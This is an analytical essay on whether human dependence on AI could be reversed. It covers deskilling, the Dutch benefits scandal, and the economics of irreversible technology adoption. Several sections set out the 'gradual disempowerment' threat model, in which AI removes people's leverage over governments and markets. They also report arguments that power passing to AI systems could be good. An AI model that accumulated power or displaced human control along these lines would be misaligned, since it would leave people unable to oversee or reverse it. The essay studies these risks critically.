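Programmers used to learn a great deal from Stack Overflow, a website where anyone could ask a technical question and volunteers answered in public. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) compared activity on Stack Overflow with activity on similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and on mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less useful. They estimated that activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25 percent relative to those sites within six months of ChatGPT's release. Beginners and experienced users both posted less.

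The old answers are still there, and the site's licence allows anyone to copy them. The discussion people would have had about newer software is missing. Some of it exists in private conversations with chatbots, which AI companies may keep but other programmers can't search. Anyone with the software and enough time could work out much of the rest again.

A question-and-answer site's community may be harder to restore than its information. People ask questions where they expect good answers, and experts visit sites where they expect interesting questions, so once both groups have left, neither has much reason to return first. A hospital that changes its file format alone has the same coordination problem. Falling traffic does not show that the experts have forgotten anything. If chatbots became unavailable tomorrow, many experts could start answering questions again the same week. If that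 happened ten years from now, they would know less about current software, and some would have retired.

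## The argument that dependence on AI could not be undone

Most of the losses that researchers have measured so far look recoverable. Some writers nevertheless expect people to become dependent on AI for good. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. When AI does people's work, their skills decay, and so do the institutions that taught and used those skills.
2. The longer this lasts, the more it costs to rebuild them.
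3. The people who are harmed lose the economic and political leverage they would need to force a return.
4. No outside group keeps the lost capacity.
5. Therefore the dependence becomes permanent.

The first two premises lead only to a costly reversal, since a society that badly wanted its skills back could still pay to relearn them. The third, from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), explains why nobody would pay. The fourth rules out help from elsewhere. Even with all four premises, "permanent" can only mean practically rather than truly irreversible, because people could rediscover most practical skills by experiment, as American scientists did with Fogbank.

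### Decay and the cost of rebuilding

The evidence for the first premise is stronger for beginners than for experts. Students and programmers learned less when AI did the work for them, but few studies show experienced people losing skills they already had.

Decay could also begin before AI can do a job. A student who expects AI to read scans by 2036 has little reason to start long medical training now, and a hospital that expects the same has little reason to pay for it. The resulting shortage of radiologists makes AI more necessary, whether or not it is ready. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment.

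People don't always stop learning skills that AI is expected to take over. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals went on training them, and nearly a decade later many still could not hire enough. Some skills survive without any economic use. Computers have beaten the best chess players since 1997, yet millions of people still learn the game. Radiology would be harder to preserve as a hobby, because it needs patients and scanners.

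The second premise fits most of the historical cases, but a rising cost can still have a limit, such as the price of building a new network of radio beacons. The cost can also fall if someone finds a better way to rebuild, and AI may provide one.

### AI as a means of recovery

Video games offer an early example. Programmers write a game in source code, which people can read and change, and a compiler turns it into instructions for the machine. Companies sell the instructions and have sometimes lost the source code. Hobbyists can recreate it through matching decompilation, which means writing new code until it compiles to the same instructions as the original game.

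Reverse engineering a video game of moderate size used to take a group of volunteers years, according to Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*. By October 2026, AI had made it far easier, although good results still took some human guidance and review. People do it to find glitches, run old games on new machines, or recreate code that may be lost.

The new code does the same job as the old, but it can't restore the original programmers' comments. AI works well here partly because the finished game survives, so people can check the new code against it exactly. No such check exists for Greek fire, and a trainee radiologist's work falls in between, since doctors can compare some readings with later biopsies and operations.

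AI also damaged the community that used to do this work by hand. Volunteers had followed each other's progress on decomp.dev, a site launched in 2024. Its creator has closed the public index of projects, according to Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index*, and told users that AI had broken the community side of decompilation. Koebler reports that some people were taking volunteers' unfinished projects, having AI complete them, and contributing little in return. The volunteers still know how to decompile a game by hand, but if newcomers never learn, recovering lost code will become another task that people can't do without AI.

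AI could teach endangered skills in addition to rebuilding their products, but there is little evidence on how well it teaches. In the Turkish school experiment, the AI tutor neither harmed nor clearly improved exam results. AI could also interview retiring experts at little cost, but it would probably miss details the experts had never noticed themselves, such as the short wire in the lasers Collins studied.

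### Planned withdrawal and sudden loss

AI can help people learn to manage without it only while it is still running. Suppose a hospital needs 20 radiologists to read its scans without AI, and only two of its staff still know how. Training takes four years, and each expert can train three people at a time.

| How the hospital stops using AI | Radiologists after 4 years | After 8 years | After 12 years |
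|---|---|---|---|
| Planned: AI reads the scans while the experts teach | 8 | 32 | More than enough |
| Planned: AI also helps to teach, so each expert can train nine people | 20 | More than enough | More than enough |
| Sudden: the experts spend half their time on urgent scans and train half as many people | 5 | About 12 | About 31 |

With these invented numbers, a planned withdrawal takes four to eight years and a sudden one takes twelve. During the first four years after a sudden loss, the hospital could read only about a twentieth of its scans. It would eventually regain the skill, but some patients would have died of undetected illnesses.

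A planned withdrawal has to include retraining. In the model from *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026), people whose ability has fallen below a threshold do not recover just by stopping AI use. They also need something like apprenticeships or protected time to practise.

How hard it is to give up AI also depends on the reason for doing so. A country that gives up AI because of its price can use it to teach people until the last day. If people have stopped trusting the AI, they will need to check what it teaches, and they may no longer have the experts to do so. It might be safer to learn from an older system that they still trust.

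A sudden loss of AI could follow a war, a cyberattack, or the emergency shutdown of a dangerous system. Some AI might survive, because people who had downloaded a model could still run it on their own computers, but those computers need electricity and spare parts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that a fallback helps only if it still works under the conditions that caused the failure. For example, a hospital could not use a manual stored on the network that had failed.

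### What remains after an AI system fails

Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, describes six kinds of loss that can remain after an organisation withdraws a failed AI system: public distrust, responsibility that nobody accepts, staff who can no longer do the task, false records, procedures designed around the system, and harm that nobody has put right.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is the better documented of Frimpong's two cases. Between 2013 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority flagged possibly fraudulent claims with a self-learning system that treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. The authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud and often made them repay tens of thousands of euros. In more than 1,600 cases, child protection services took children from affected families. The government resigned in January 2021, and reports that year showed fewer than half of the recognised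 victims had received compensation.

The software was only part of the cause, since officials also demanded full repayment over small mistakes. Still, this one failure caused losses that were not equally reversible. The authority could switch off the system at once. It could also correct its records and repay the money, at a cost, but nobody could give the children back the years they had spent away from their parents.

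Frimpong has less evidence that staff lose their abilities. The other case is a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned after it marked down women's applications, and Frimpong concedes that no independent account shows how the tool affected the company's recruiters afterwards. Frimpong proposes a checklist for withdrawing a system, which includes saving its past decisions, searching current records for its labels, and testing whether staff can do the task without it. Frimpong doubts that many organisations will follow the list voluntarily, because doing so honestly would mean collecting evidence against themselves.

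### How people could lose the power to turn back

Governments and markets serve people partly because they need them. Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60 percent of national output in the United States goes to pay for labour, and that consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs some of them to cooperate. In August 1991, members of an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup in Moscow soon collapsed.

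Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove this need. Companies would no longer depend on workers, governments would get most of their revenue from taxing AI profits, and automated weapons would replace soldiers, who can refuse orders. They compare such governments with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can therefore pay less attention to their citizens. Oil does not always have this effect. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, though it had been one long before and still needed its people's work and taxes.

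Losing this leverage can make dependence on AI practically irreversible even if nothing has been destroyed. Suppose that returning a country's public services to human staff would cost taxpayers $100 billion and be worth $150 billion to them, but the government would lose $40 billion in revenue from AI companies. If citizens can make refusing cost the government $60 billion, through strikes and unpaid taxes, it will order the return. If AI has taken over so much work that citizens can make refusing cost only $20 billion, the government will refuse. Returning would cost taxpayers the same amount in both cases, and the teachers and textbooks may all still be there.

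Kulveit and colleagues warn that the obvious remedy, taxing AI and paying everyone an income, could weaken people further, because they would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Competition also makes it harder to limit AI. A company that keeps its human staff may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that limits AI may fall behind its rivals. Companies that gain business by using AI can then spend some of their profits on lobbying against limits. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of human influence could become "effectively irreversible", although they believe that people can still prevent it.

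People may also stop wanting to go back. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) uses the term "preference inversion" for the condition in which people can no longer do a task alone, prefer to leave it to AI, and deny or discount the loss. Nobody would then push to reverse the dependence, even where people still had the leverage to do so. This prediction would be hard to test, because someone who prefers to use AI may be right to prefer it.

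### Objections to the loss of leverage

Many readers of *Gradual Disempowerment* doubt that everyone would lose power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique posted online, points out that people would still own the companies and the computers. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to those owners, and if they did, governments could tax them heavily. The critique therefore expects power to pass to a small group of people. It rates the loss of power by all humans as about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend. This estimate is a guess that assumes developers have solved the technical problem of alignment.

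*Also very rough response*, a reply to the critique, questions whether formal power would remain real power. British officials do many things in the name of the King, who decides almost none of them. An owner who approves whatever an AI system recommends could end up in a similar position.

Who is right matters less for whether the dependence could be reversed. If a few owners kept control, they could restore human work whenever they liked. But no one else could make them do it, so the dependence would be practically irreversible for most people.

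The critique's other main objection is that a slow process leaves people time to respond, with AI's help. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, similarly argues that such scenarios count only the feedback that makes matters worse and omit organised resistance. People have often fought new technology. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise.

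The record of such resistance supports both sides. In 2023 Hollywood's writers went on strike for nearly five months and won limits on how studios could use AI, because the studios still needed them. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines stayed in use. Resistance can therefore work, but only while people can still withhold something that others need. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) reaches a similar result about bargaining with AI itself, that only those who control something the AI cannot get elsewhere have any leverage over it. By that test, the electricians who keep a data centre running might keep their influence longer than radiologists replaced by AI.

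A slow change also gives people time to get used to it. The critique is right that the problem will be easier to understand once it has begun, but by then the people who understand it may have less power to act.

### Whether anyone would keep the lost skills

The fourth premise is the easiest to defeat, because a single group that keeps a skill can teach it to everyone else. The group is more likely to keep the skill if its members actually work without AI, because in Lambiotte's model AI users' skill fades.

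Jedlička expects countries to follow different paths. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States does, and China's government controls both the technology and public discussion of it. These differences make a uniform worldwide outcome less likely, but countries with different rules could still lose the same skills. European doctors, for example, could use AI under strict regulation and still forget how to read a scan.

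Having many countries makes it less likely that a skill disappears everywhere only if they decide independently. Suppose each of 20 countries has an 80 percent chance of losing a skill. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all 20 lose it is about 1 percent. But suppose there is a 50 percent chance that competition forces every country to give the skill up, and that otherwise each has an independent 60 percent chance of losing it. Each country's overall risk is still 80 percent, but the chance that all of them lose the skill is about 50 percent.

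Kulveit and colleagues fear that kind of common pressure because a country that held back could become poorer and weaker than its rivals. But a group that falls behind can still survive. About 400,000 Amish people in North America avoid much modern technology, many of them still farm with horses, and their numbers double roughly every 20 years. This is partly because the United States and Canada protect them and buy their goods. They have also kept up farming and carpentry, which need far less equipment than modern medicine.

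So the fourth premise is doubtful for simple or widely valued skills and more plausible for expensive ones that only a few institutions teach. The premise also has to stay true. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a society's failure to recover by some arbitrary date does not show that its loss is permanent. Anyone who claims that a loss is permanent has to explain why the obstacles to recovery would last. For example, if dependence lasted 50 years because one group of rulers preferred it, their successors might still end it.

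### Which layers of dependence could people undo?

People can depend on AI in several ways at once, and some are much easier to undo than others. The table covers a planned withdrawal. Its recovery times and classes are judgements based loosely on the historical cases, because nobody has measured most of the recovery times.

| Layer | What would have to return | Who could bring it about | Likely time (judgement) | Class of loss (judgement) |
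|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The same service from another company | The organisation that uses it | Months | Costly reversal |
| Workflow | Procedures, staff and records that work without AI | The organisation, if it has the money | One to three years | Costly reversal |
| Individual skill | People who can do the task acceptably alone | Employers who pay for practice, and the workers themselves | Weeks for a rusty skill, years for a difficult one that people never learned | Costly reversal |
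| Training of experts | Teachers, trainee posts and supervised cases | Professions, employers and governments acting together | Ten to twenty years, or longer if no teachers remain | Costly reversal, or practical irreversibility if they can't agree who pays |
| Shared knowledge | Methods and findings that people no longer know or record | Researchers and archives | Years to decades | Costly reversal for what people can rediscover, true irreversibility for unrecorded originals |
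| Political leverage | People's ability to make a refusal costly for those in power | Those who hold power, or citizens whom they still need | Unknown | Practical irreversibility if the third premise holds |

The entries for suppliers and workflows are the most reliable, because organisations change software and procedures all the time. The estimate for expert training is rougher and allows for one or two generations of trainees, some of whom would have to become teachers before the profession could grow. Park and colleagues call dependence "practically irreversible" when institutions keep little ability to train beginners, but in their model this makes recovery slow, which doesn't by itself mean that nobody will attempt it.

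Political leverage is the most uncertain entry. People have regained lost political power many times, but always from rulers who needed their work, taxes or obedience. No government has ever been able to do without all three, so there is no direct historical test of whether people could regain power from a government that didn't need them.

The layers also affect one another. A hospital can rewrite its procedures in a year, but it can't use them without radiologists, and it can't train radiologists if nobody will fund the posts. If people lost their political leverage, all the other layers could become practically irreversible too, even those an organisation could now restore within months.

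### Could permanent reliance be harmless?

Humanity already depends permanently on some technologies. Eight billion people could not live by hunting and gathering, yet hardly anyone considers this dependence on farming a catastrophe. Roughly half of the world's people eat food grown with synthetic nitrogen fertiliser, which chemists learned to make only in the early twentieth century.

Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, describe the same pattern in mental work. People have long used writing, numerals and machines to remember and calculate, and this often led them to specialise in other things without any general decline. But Gutoreva and colleagues think AI is different because it also weighs evidence and recommends decisions. Someone who uses a calculator can still judge whether the answer makes sense, but someone who leaves that judgement to AI as well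 may miss a mistake. Gutoreva and colleagues warn that independent judgement could become too hard to regain.

Other writers would welcome a transfer of power. In a comment on *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit's forum post about the paper, Matthew Barnett suggests that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good. The aristocracy lost influence during the industrial revolution, and few people regret it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that AI which reliably served human interests might govern better than people, who are selfish and often incompetent, so refusing to hand over decisions could be a serious mistake.

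The comparison with the aristocracy leaves out who gained power. Aristocrats lost it to other people, and their descendants could live under the same laws as everyone else. If power passed to AI systems, or to the few people who owned them, the rest of humanity would have no guarantee of a similar position.

Permanent reliance is harmless only if the technology stays available and keeps serving the people who need it. Fertiliser meets these conditions fairly well because many companies make it, thousands of engineers understand the process, and farmers can see when a crop fails. AI meets them less well because a few companies supply the most capable systems, and even the developers can't fully explain how those systems reach their answers. People who also relied on AI to check those answers might not find out that it had stopped serving them.

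## How reversal costs change the decision to adopt or wait

When a hospital decides whether to adopt an AI system, nobody yet knows how well the system will work over many years or how hard it would be to give up. The hospital could wait for better evidence, but its patients would go without any benefits in the meantime. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, mostly in disputes over land and pollution.

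### The value of waiting to learn

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that the prospect of learning more is a reason to put off an irreversible decision. Claude Henry published the same result that year and called it the irreversibility effect. The effect doesn't depend on people being averse to risk, so an example can use simple averages.

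Suppose a society gains 10 by adopting a technology now. There is a 0.7 probability that the technology later proves good, which brings a further gain of 50, and a 0.3 probability that it proves bad, which brings a loss of 100. A society that waits forgoes the 10, learns whether the technology is good, and adopts it only if it is. Waiting is therefore worth 0.7 × 50, or 35.

A society that adopts now can still escape the bad outcome by paying the reversal cost, R, and it will do so if R is less than 100. Adopting now is worth

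10 + 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × min(R, 100) = 45 − 0.3 × min(R, 100)

| Reversal cost (R) | Adopting now | Waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 39 | 35 | Adopt now |
| About 33 | 35 | 35 | Equal |
| 60 | 27 | 35 | Wait |
| 150 | 15 | 35 | Wait |
| Reversal impossible | 15 | 35 | Wait |

Adopting early and waiting break even when a 30 percent chance of paying the reversal cost, R, cancels out the early gain of 10. Once R exceeds 100, its size makes no difference. Nobody would pay more than 100 to avoid a loss of 100, so the decision is the same as if adoption were truly irreversible.

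Now suppose that reversal is impossible and that a planner ignores learning. The planner assumes that a society that waits will still have to choose blindly later, and that adopting then will be worth 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100, or 5. Since adopting now is worth 15, the planner adopts at once. In fact the society would know by then whether the technology was good, so waiting is worth 35. The difference of 30 between the two values of waiting is the quasi-option value, which is what a society gains by keeping its choice open so that it can act on what it learns. Subtracting it from early adoption's apparent advantage of 10 makes adopting now worse than waiting by 20.

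Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, distinguishes this from the option value that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck use in their work on business investment, which compares being free to wait with having to decide now or never. In the example, their measure is 35 minus 15, or 20, so the term "option value" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies which one is meant.

When reversal costs are low, information is also useful to a society that has already adopted a technology. If the reversal cost R is 20, learning that the technology is bad lets such a society save 80, an average gain of 24. Waiting raises the value of the information by only 6, from 24 to 30, which is less than the 10 that waiting costs.

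According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, waiting gains nothing if people can't learn more in the meantime. In the example, waiting beats irreversible adoption only if it has more than a one-in-three chance of revealing whether the technology is good.

### When the harm continues

In the example so far, the bad outcome does its damage once. If it instead does 100 in damage in each of ten periods, a reversal cost of 200 is no longer equivalent to true irreversibility. A society that reverses immediately loses only 200, while one that can't reverse loses 1,000.

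Because a society that waits avoids the bad outcome altogether, adopting now is worthwhile only if the early gain is greater than the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by the loss. With an early gain of 10, this gives a highest acceptable probability for each case:

| Case | Loss if the technology is bad | Expected loss at a probability of 30% | Highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|---|
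| One period of harm, R = 20 | 20 | 6 | 50% |
| One period of harm, no reversal | 100 | 30 | 10% |
| Ten periods of harm, R = 200 | 200 | 60 | 5% |
| Ten periods of harm, no reversal | 1,000 | 300 | 1% |

At a probability of 30 percent and an early gain of 10, the society should wait in both ten-period cases. With an early gain of 100, it should adopt if it can reverse the change for 200 and wait if it cannot. For any early gain between 60 and 300, the decision depends on whether reversal is possible.

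The loss stays at 200 only if people notice the harm and end it immediately. If they need four periods to notice, they lose 400 before they act and 600 in total. If rebuilding takes another three periods, the total is 900, which is nearly as bad as never going back. A hospital would face this rebuilding delay if it had to train radiologists for years before it could stop using a harmful AI system.

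Abandoning a technology also does not undo the harm it has already caused. Governments eventually banned leaded petrol, but it had already caused lead poisoning, as a commentary in Business and Finance notes.

A change is practically irreversible if it could be reversed, here for 200, but nobody is expected to pay. If that forecast is right, the society loses 1,000, the same as if reversal were impossible. If there is instead a 10 percent chance in each period that a new government will pay while reversal is still worthwhile, the average loss falls to about 710.

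### Precautions that cannot be undone

Spending on a precaution can be irreversible, and so can the damage it is meant to prevent. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, explains that these two kinds of irreversibility work in opposite directions. A power company that installs equipment to clean its smoke can't get the money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait before requiring the equipment. But a lake that has turned acidic may never recover, which is a reason to act early. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out both kinds, so it can be biased toward acting too early or too late. Both matter more when people are very uncertain and expect to learn quickly.

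Suppose a health ministry could spend 20 on a centre that trains radiologists to work without AI. It could not resell the centre. There is a 30 percent chance that AI will prove bad, in which case the centre would save 100. Building it now is worth 0.3 × 100 − 20, or 10.

If the ministry waits, it can build the centre only if it turns out to need one. Building now is worth 0.3 × 100 − 20, or 10. If a late centre would still save 100, waiting is worth 0.3 × (100 − 20), or 24, and the ministry should wait. But experienced teachers may retire in the meantime, which would make a late centre less useful. If it would save only 50, waiting is worth 9, and the ministry should build now. The break-even point is a saving of about 53, so the ministry needs to know how quickly the expertise is disappearing as well as how likely it is to need the centre.

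### When learning justifies less caution

Arrow, Fisher and Henry assumed either an all-or-nothing choice or benefits proportional to the amount invested. In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein showed that the irreversibility effect doesn't always hold in other cases, and gave a test for when it does.

In the example, a society that now puts the chance of a bad outcome at 30 percent expects to learn the truth, after which it will put the chance at either 0 or 100 percent. Epstein's test considers how slightly more of today's action would affect future welfare, and compares the effect at the present belief with the average effect across the possible later beliefs. At 30 percent, committing to the technology early does not reduce future welfare, because the society would adopt it later anyway. Once the society learns the truth, the early commitment makes no difference in seven cases out of ten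 and reduces welfare by 100 in the other three, an average loss of 30. Learning therefore weakens the case for early adoption here by 30, which is the quasi-option value. In other problems learning strengthens the case, and in some the test is inconclusive.

Epstein's conditions give no answer for some problems, including climate policy. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, found that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither condition. They then added uncertainty, learning and irreversibility to an existing empirical model. For most of the values they tried, they found that the prospect of better information justified cutting emissions less now.

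*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) compares two economies that face the same risk, only one of which expects scientists to learn more about it. That economy has a reason to wait, because it can postpone its sacrifices until it knows how large they need to be ("learn then act"). But delaying also increases the risk it faces later, which is a reason to act early ("act then learn").

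Irreversibility matters in such a model only if people will later want to undo more than they can. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for a long time, but people can make up for high emissions now by cutting later emissions, at most to zero. Gollier and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone would want emissions to go below zero. That was a reasonable view in 2000, but many governments now plan to remove carbon dioxide from the air.

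Which effect is stronger depends on how much more people value extra income when they are poor than when they are rich. Gollier and colleagues show that for a common family of preferences, the prospect of learning justifies earlier prevention only if a measure of risk aversion is below 1. At exactly 1, a 1 percent rise in income is worth as much to a poor person as to a rich one. Above 1, where economists often set the value, it is worth more to the poor person, and the prospect of learning justifies less prevention now.

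Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, defend the original result. They argue that several conditions others considered necessary are only sufficient, so the effect can hold when those conditions fail. They also point out that the flexible choice is sometimes to invest more. Suppose a firm must buy its machines before it knows the price of its product, but can hire workers afterwards. If workers can't easily replace machines, a firm with few machines can't expand when the price is high. Buying more machines keeps more options open, so a firm that expects to learn the price should buy more.

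Narain and colleagues accept two exceptions, one of which concerns saving. Suppose people expect to learn the return on their savings before deciding how much to keep invested. If they strongly prefer steady spending, they save less at the start, even though saving more would leave them more to invest later, because better information will help them use whatever they have. Narain and colleagues think this case is probably unimportant in practice. That seems premature, since household studies often find that people are rather unwilling to shift their spending from one period to another.

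These exceptions matter when a society can choose how much of a technology to use, or when it must give up a lot of income to be cautious. They don't affect the all-or-nothing example. A planner can't assume that expecting more research always calls for more caution today.

### Why slow adoption might be best

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to AI. In their model, every sector can use either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may cause a disaster, such as mass unemployment or cyberattacks that disrupt production, which damages the sectors using it and leaves some of them unable to switch back. The longer society goes without a disaster, the less likely people think one is to happen.

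In their numerical example, the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 or 3.8 percent. The initial chance that a disaster is coming is 20 percent, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. The damage is between one and five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors that use the new technology can't switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance that one is still coming has fallen to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. The best policy is to adopt the new technology in the least dangerous sectors first. Adoption reaches all sectors after about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and after almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 percent.

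In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly. They assume that a more capable technology also does more damage, so the possible loss grows along with the benefits. And when most of the benefits lie far in the future, waiting a few years gives up relatively little.

The share of sectors that can't switch back has a large effect on these times. Other values in their formula give the following results:

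| Sectors that cannot switch back | Years to full adoption at 2.6% | Years to full adoption at 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43 | 59 |
| 10% | 22 | 34 |
| 1% | 5 | 9 |

The model has no costly reversals. A sector either switches back without loss or stays stuck at a very large loss. For the most dangerous sector, being stuck is as bad as losing more than 300 years of its current output at the slower rate, and more than 2,000 years at the faster rate.

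Suppose instead that half the sectors could switch back only by paying 20 years' worth of output, and the rest could do so for free. By the same reasoning, every sector would adopt the technology after about 11 years at the slower rate of improvement and about 5 at the faster one. Even with this large reversal cost, adoption is much quicker than in the original model, and faster improvement now leads to earlier adoption. The paradox in the original model therefore depends on some losses being truly irreversible.

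Acemoglu and Lensman's example of irreversibility is chatbots in secondary schools, which they say may be impossible to withdraw even if they prove to harm learning. A ban would be hard to enforce, since many pupils would keep using chatbots at home. But teachers still know how to teach without them, so for now their adoption looks costly to reverse, or at worst practically irreversible.

The finding about private companies depends less on this assumption. A company that bears only part of the damage will adopt the technology sooner than society would want, whether the damage is permanent or just expensive to undo. The sectors that adopt first may also be the wrong ones. For example, a social media platform could profit from AI-generated disinformation that is disastrous for a democracy.

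### When people learn only by using AI

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about the danger as time passes, even if nobody uses the technology. They made this assumption for simplicity and say that many misuses could become apparent without widespread use. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replaces this assumption with learning by doing. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI, so it is zero if nobody adopts.

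Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 3. Ignoring discounting, the best level of adoption in the first period is:

| Chance that AI is harmful | If nobody can learn | If use reveals harm and adoption is reversible | If use reveals harm and adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 46% |
| 45% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

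When people can reverse adoption, AI is worth trying even if they expect to lose from it at first. If the chance of harm is 45 percent, they lose 0.35 on average in the first period but gain 0.55 in the second, because they continue only if AI turns out to be harmless. When adoption is irreversible, the prospect of learning can reduce or increase adoption. An optimistic society adopts less AI so that it has less to regret if it discovers harm, while a slightly pessimistic one adopts some to find out whether it is harmful.

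Gans calls the alternative "lab learning" because it happens outside the market. If adoption is reversible, lab learning gives no reason to speed it up or slow it down, since the results will arrive anyway. If adoption is irreversible, an optimistic society should wait for the results, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. Irreversible adoption therefore calls for more caution in both papers, which differ mainly in where the information comes from.

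Each assumption fits some harms. Regulators can test a drug before doctors prescribe it, and they could similarly test an AI system that reads scans. But Gans notes that laboratory tests may miss effects that depend on how people change their behaviour. For example, AI may make schoolwork harder to assess and discourage some students, but over time it may also give them new ways to learn. Deskilling also depends on how people change their behaviour, so a short test before launch can't show how ten years of use will affect a doctor's skills.

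Deskilling is also a difficult case for Gans's argument. In the model, any evidence of harm arrives before the second decision, and the cost of reversal does not rise in the meantime. But a profession might need ten years to notice that its beginners were not learning enough. By then, many of its teachers could have retired, which would make reversal more costly.

Learning from use also doesn't always require everyone to take part. In the first example, suppose reversal is impossible but a trial at one tenth of full scale would reveal whether the technology is good. The trial earns 1, leads to full adoption if the technology is good, and leaves the society with a tenth of the harm if it is bad. It is worth 1 + 35 − 3, or 33, compared with 15 for immediate full adoption. Small trials are less useful in Gans's model, because a trial in a tenth of the economy has only a one-in-ten chance of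 finding a harm. That assumption is reasonable for effects on a whole society, such as a loss of public trust, but too pessimistic for deskilling, since a few hospitals could show whether doctors lose their skills.

### The cost of misjudging reversibility

A planner who calls a costly reversal permanent overstates the loss and may reject a useful technology. One who calls a permanent loss costly understates it and may accept a dangerous one. The example with ten periods of harm and a reversal cost of 200 gives the price of each mistake:

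| Early gain from adopting | Cost of waiting because a reversible change seemed permanent | Cost of adopting because a permanent change seemed reversible |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 200 |
| 250 | 190 | 50 |

Wrongly assuming that reversal is impossible can be a worse mistake than wrongly assuming that it is possible. It is therefore better for a planner to estimate the chance that reversal is impossible than to assume the worst. With an early gain of 100, the society should adopt if that chance is below about 17 percent and wait if it is higher.

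Even a small chance that harm will be permanent can account for most of the expected loss. Suppose a technology proves harmful and causes a loss of 100 in each of a hundred periods. There is a 90 percent chance that people can end the harm at once at a cost of 200, and a 10 percent chance that they can never end it. The expected loss is 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 10,000, or 1,180, of which the permanent case contributes 1,000. Considering only the most likely outcome would put the loss at 200, about a sixth of the expected loss, while assuming the harm is permanent would put it at 10,000, more than eight times the expected loss.

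The size of the mistake also depends on the discount rate. The table gives the present value of losing 1 a year for different lengths of time:

| Discount rate | Loss lasting 10 years | Loss lasting 50 years | Permanent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.7 | 18.3 | 20 |
| 2% | 9.0 | 31.4 | 50 |
| 1% | 9.5 | 39.2 | 100 |

At a discount rate of 5 percent, it hardly matters whether people recover a skill after 50 years or never. At 1 percent, the permanent loss is more than twice as large as the 50-year loss. Pindyck adds that uncertainty about the discount rate gives the distant future more weight. A benefit of $100 a century from now is worth about $14 today at 2 percent and $2 at 4 percent. If the two rates are equally likely, the average value is $8, which corresponds to a rate of about 2.6 percent, lower than the 3 percent average of the two rates.

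Pindyck also warns against using an average forecast in a calculation when there may be a tipping point. Suppose a profession can rebuild itself at a cost of 200 if at least ten of its experts remain, but otherwise never recovers and loses 1,000. If forecasters see an even chance that 35 or 5 experts will remain, the average is 20, and a calculation using that average gives a loss of 200. But the profession has a 50 percent chance of never recovering, so its expected loss is 600.

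## Precautionary rules and ways to keep reversal possible

Regulators often cannot reliably calculate expected losses because they have no probabilities they trust. Many treaties and laws therefore require extra care with changes that may be impossible to undo.

### Irreversible harm in environmental law

The best-known rule of this kind is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes it in full. Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Because of the word "or", the principle applies to serious but temporary damage and, taken literally, to permanent but trivial damage. A stronger version, drafted by about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers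 and environmentalists at the Wingspread conference in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity and doesn't mention irreversibility.

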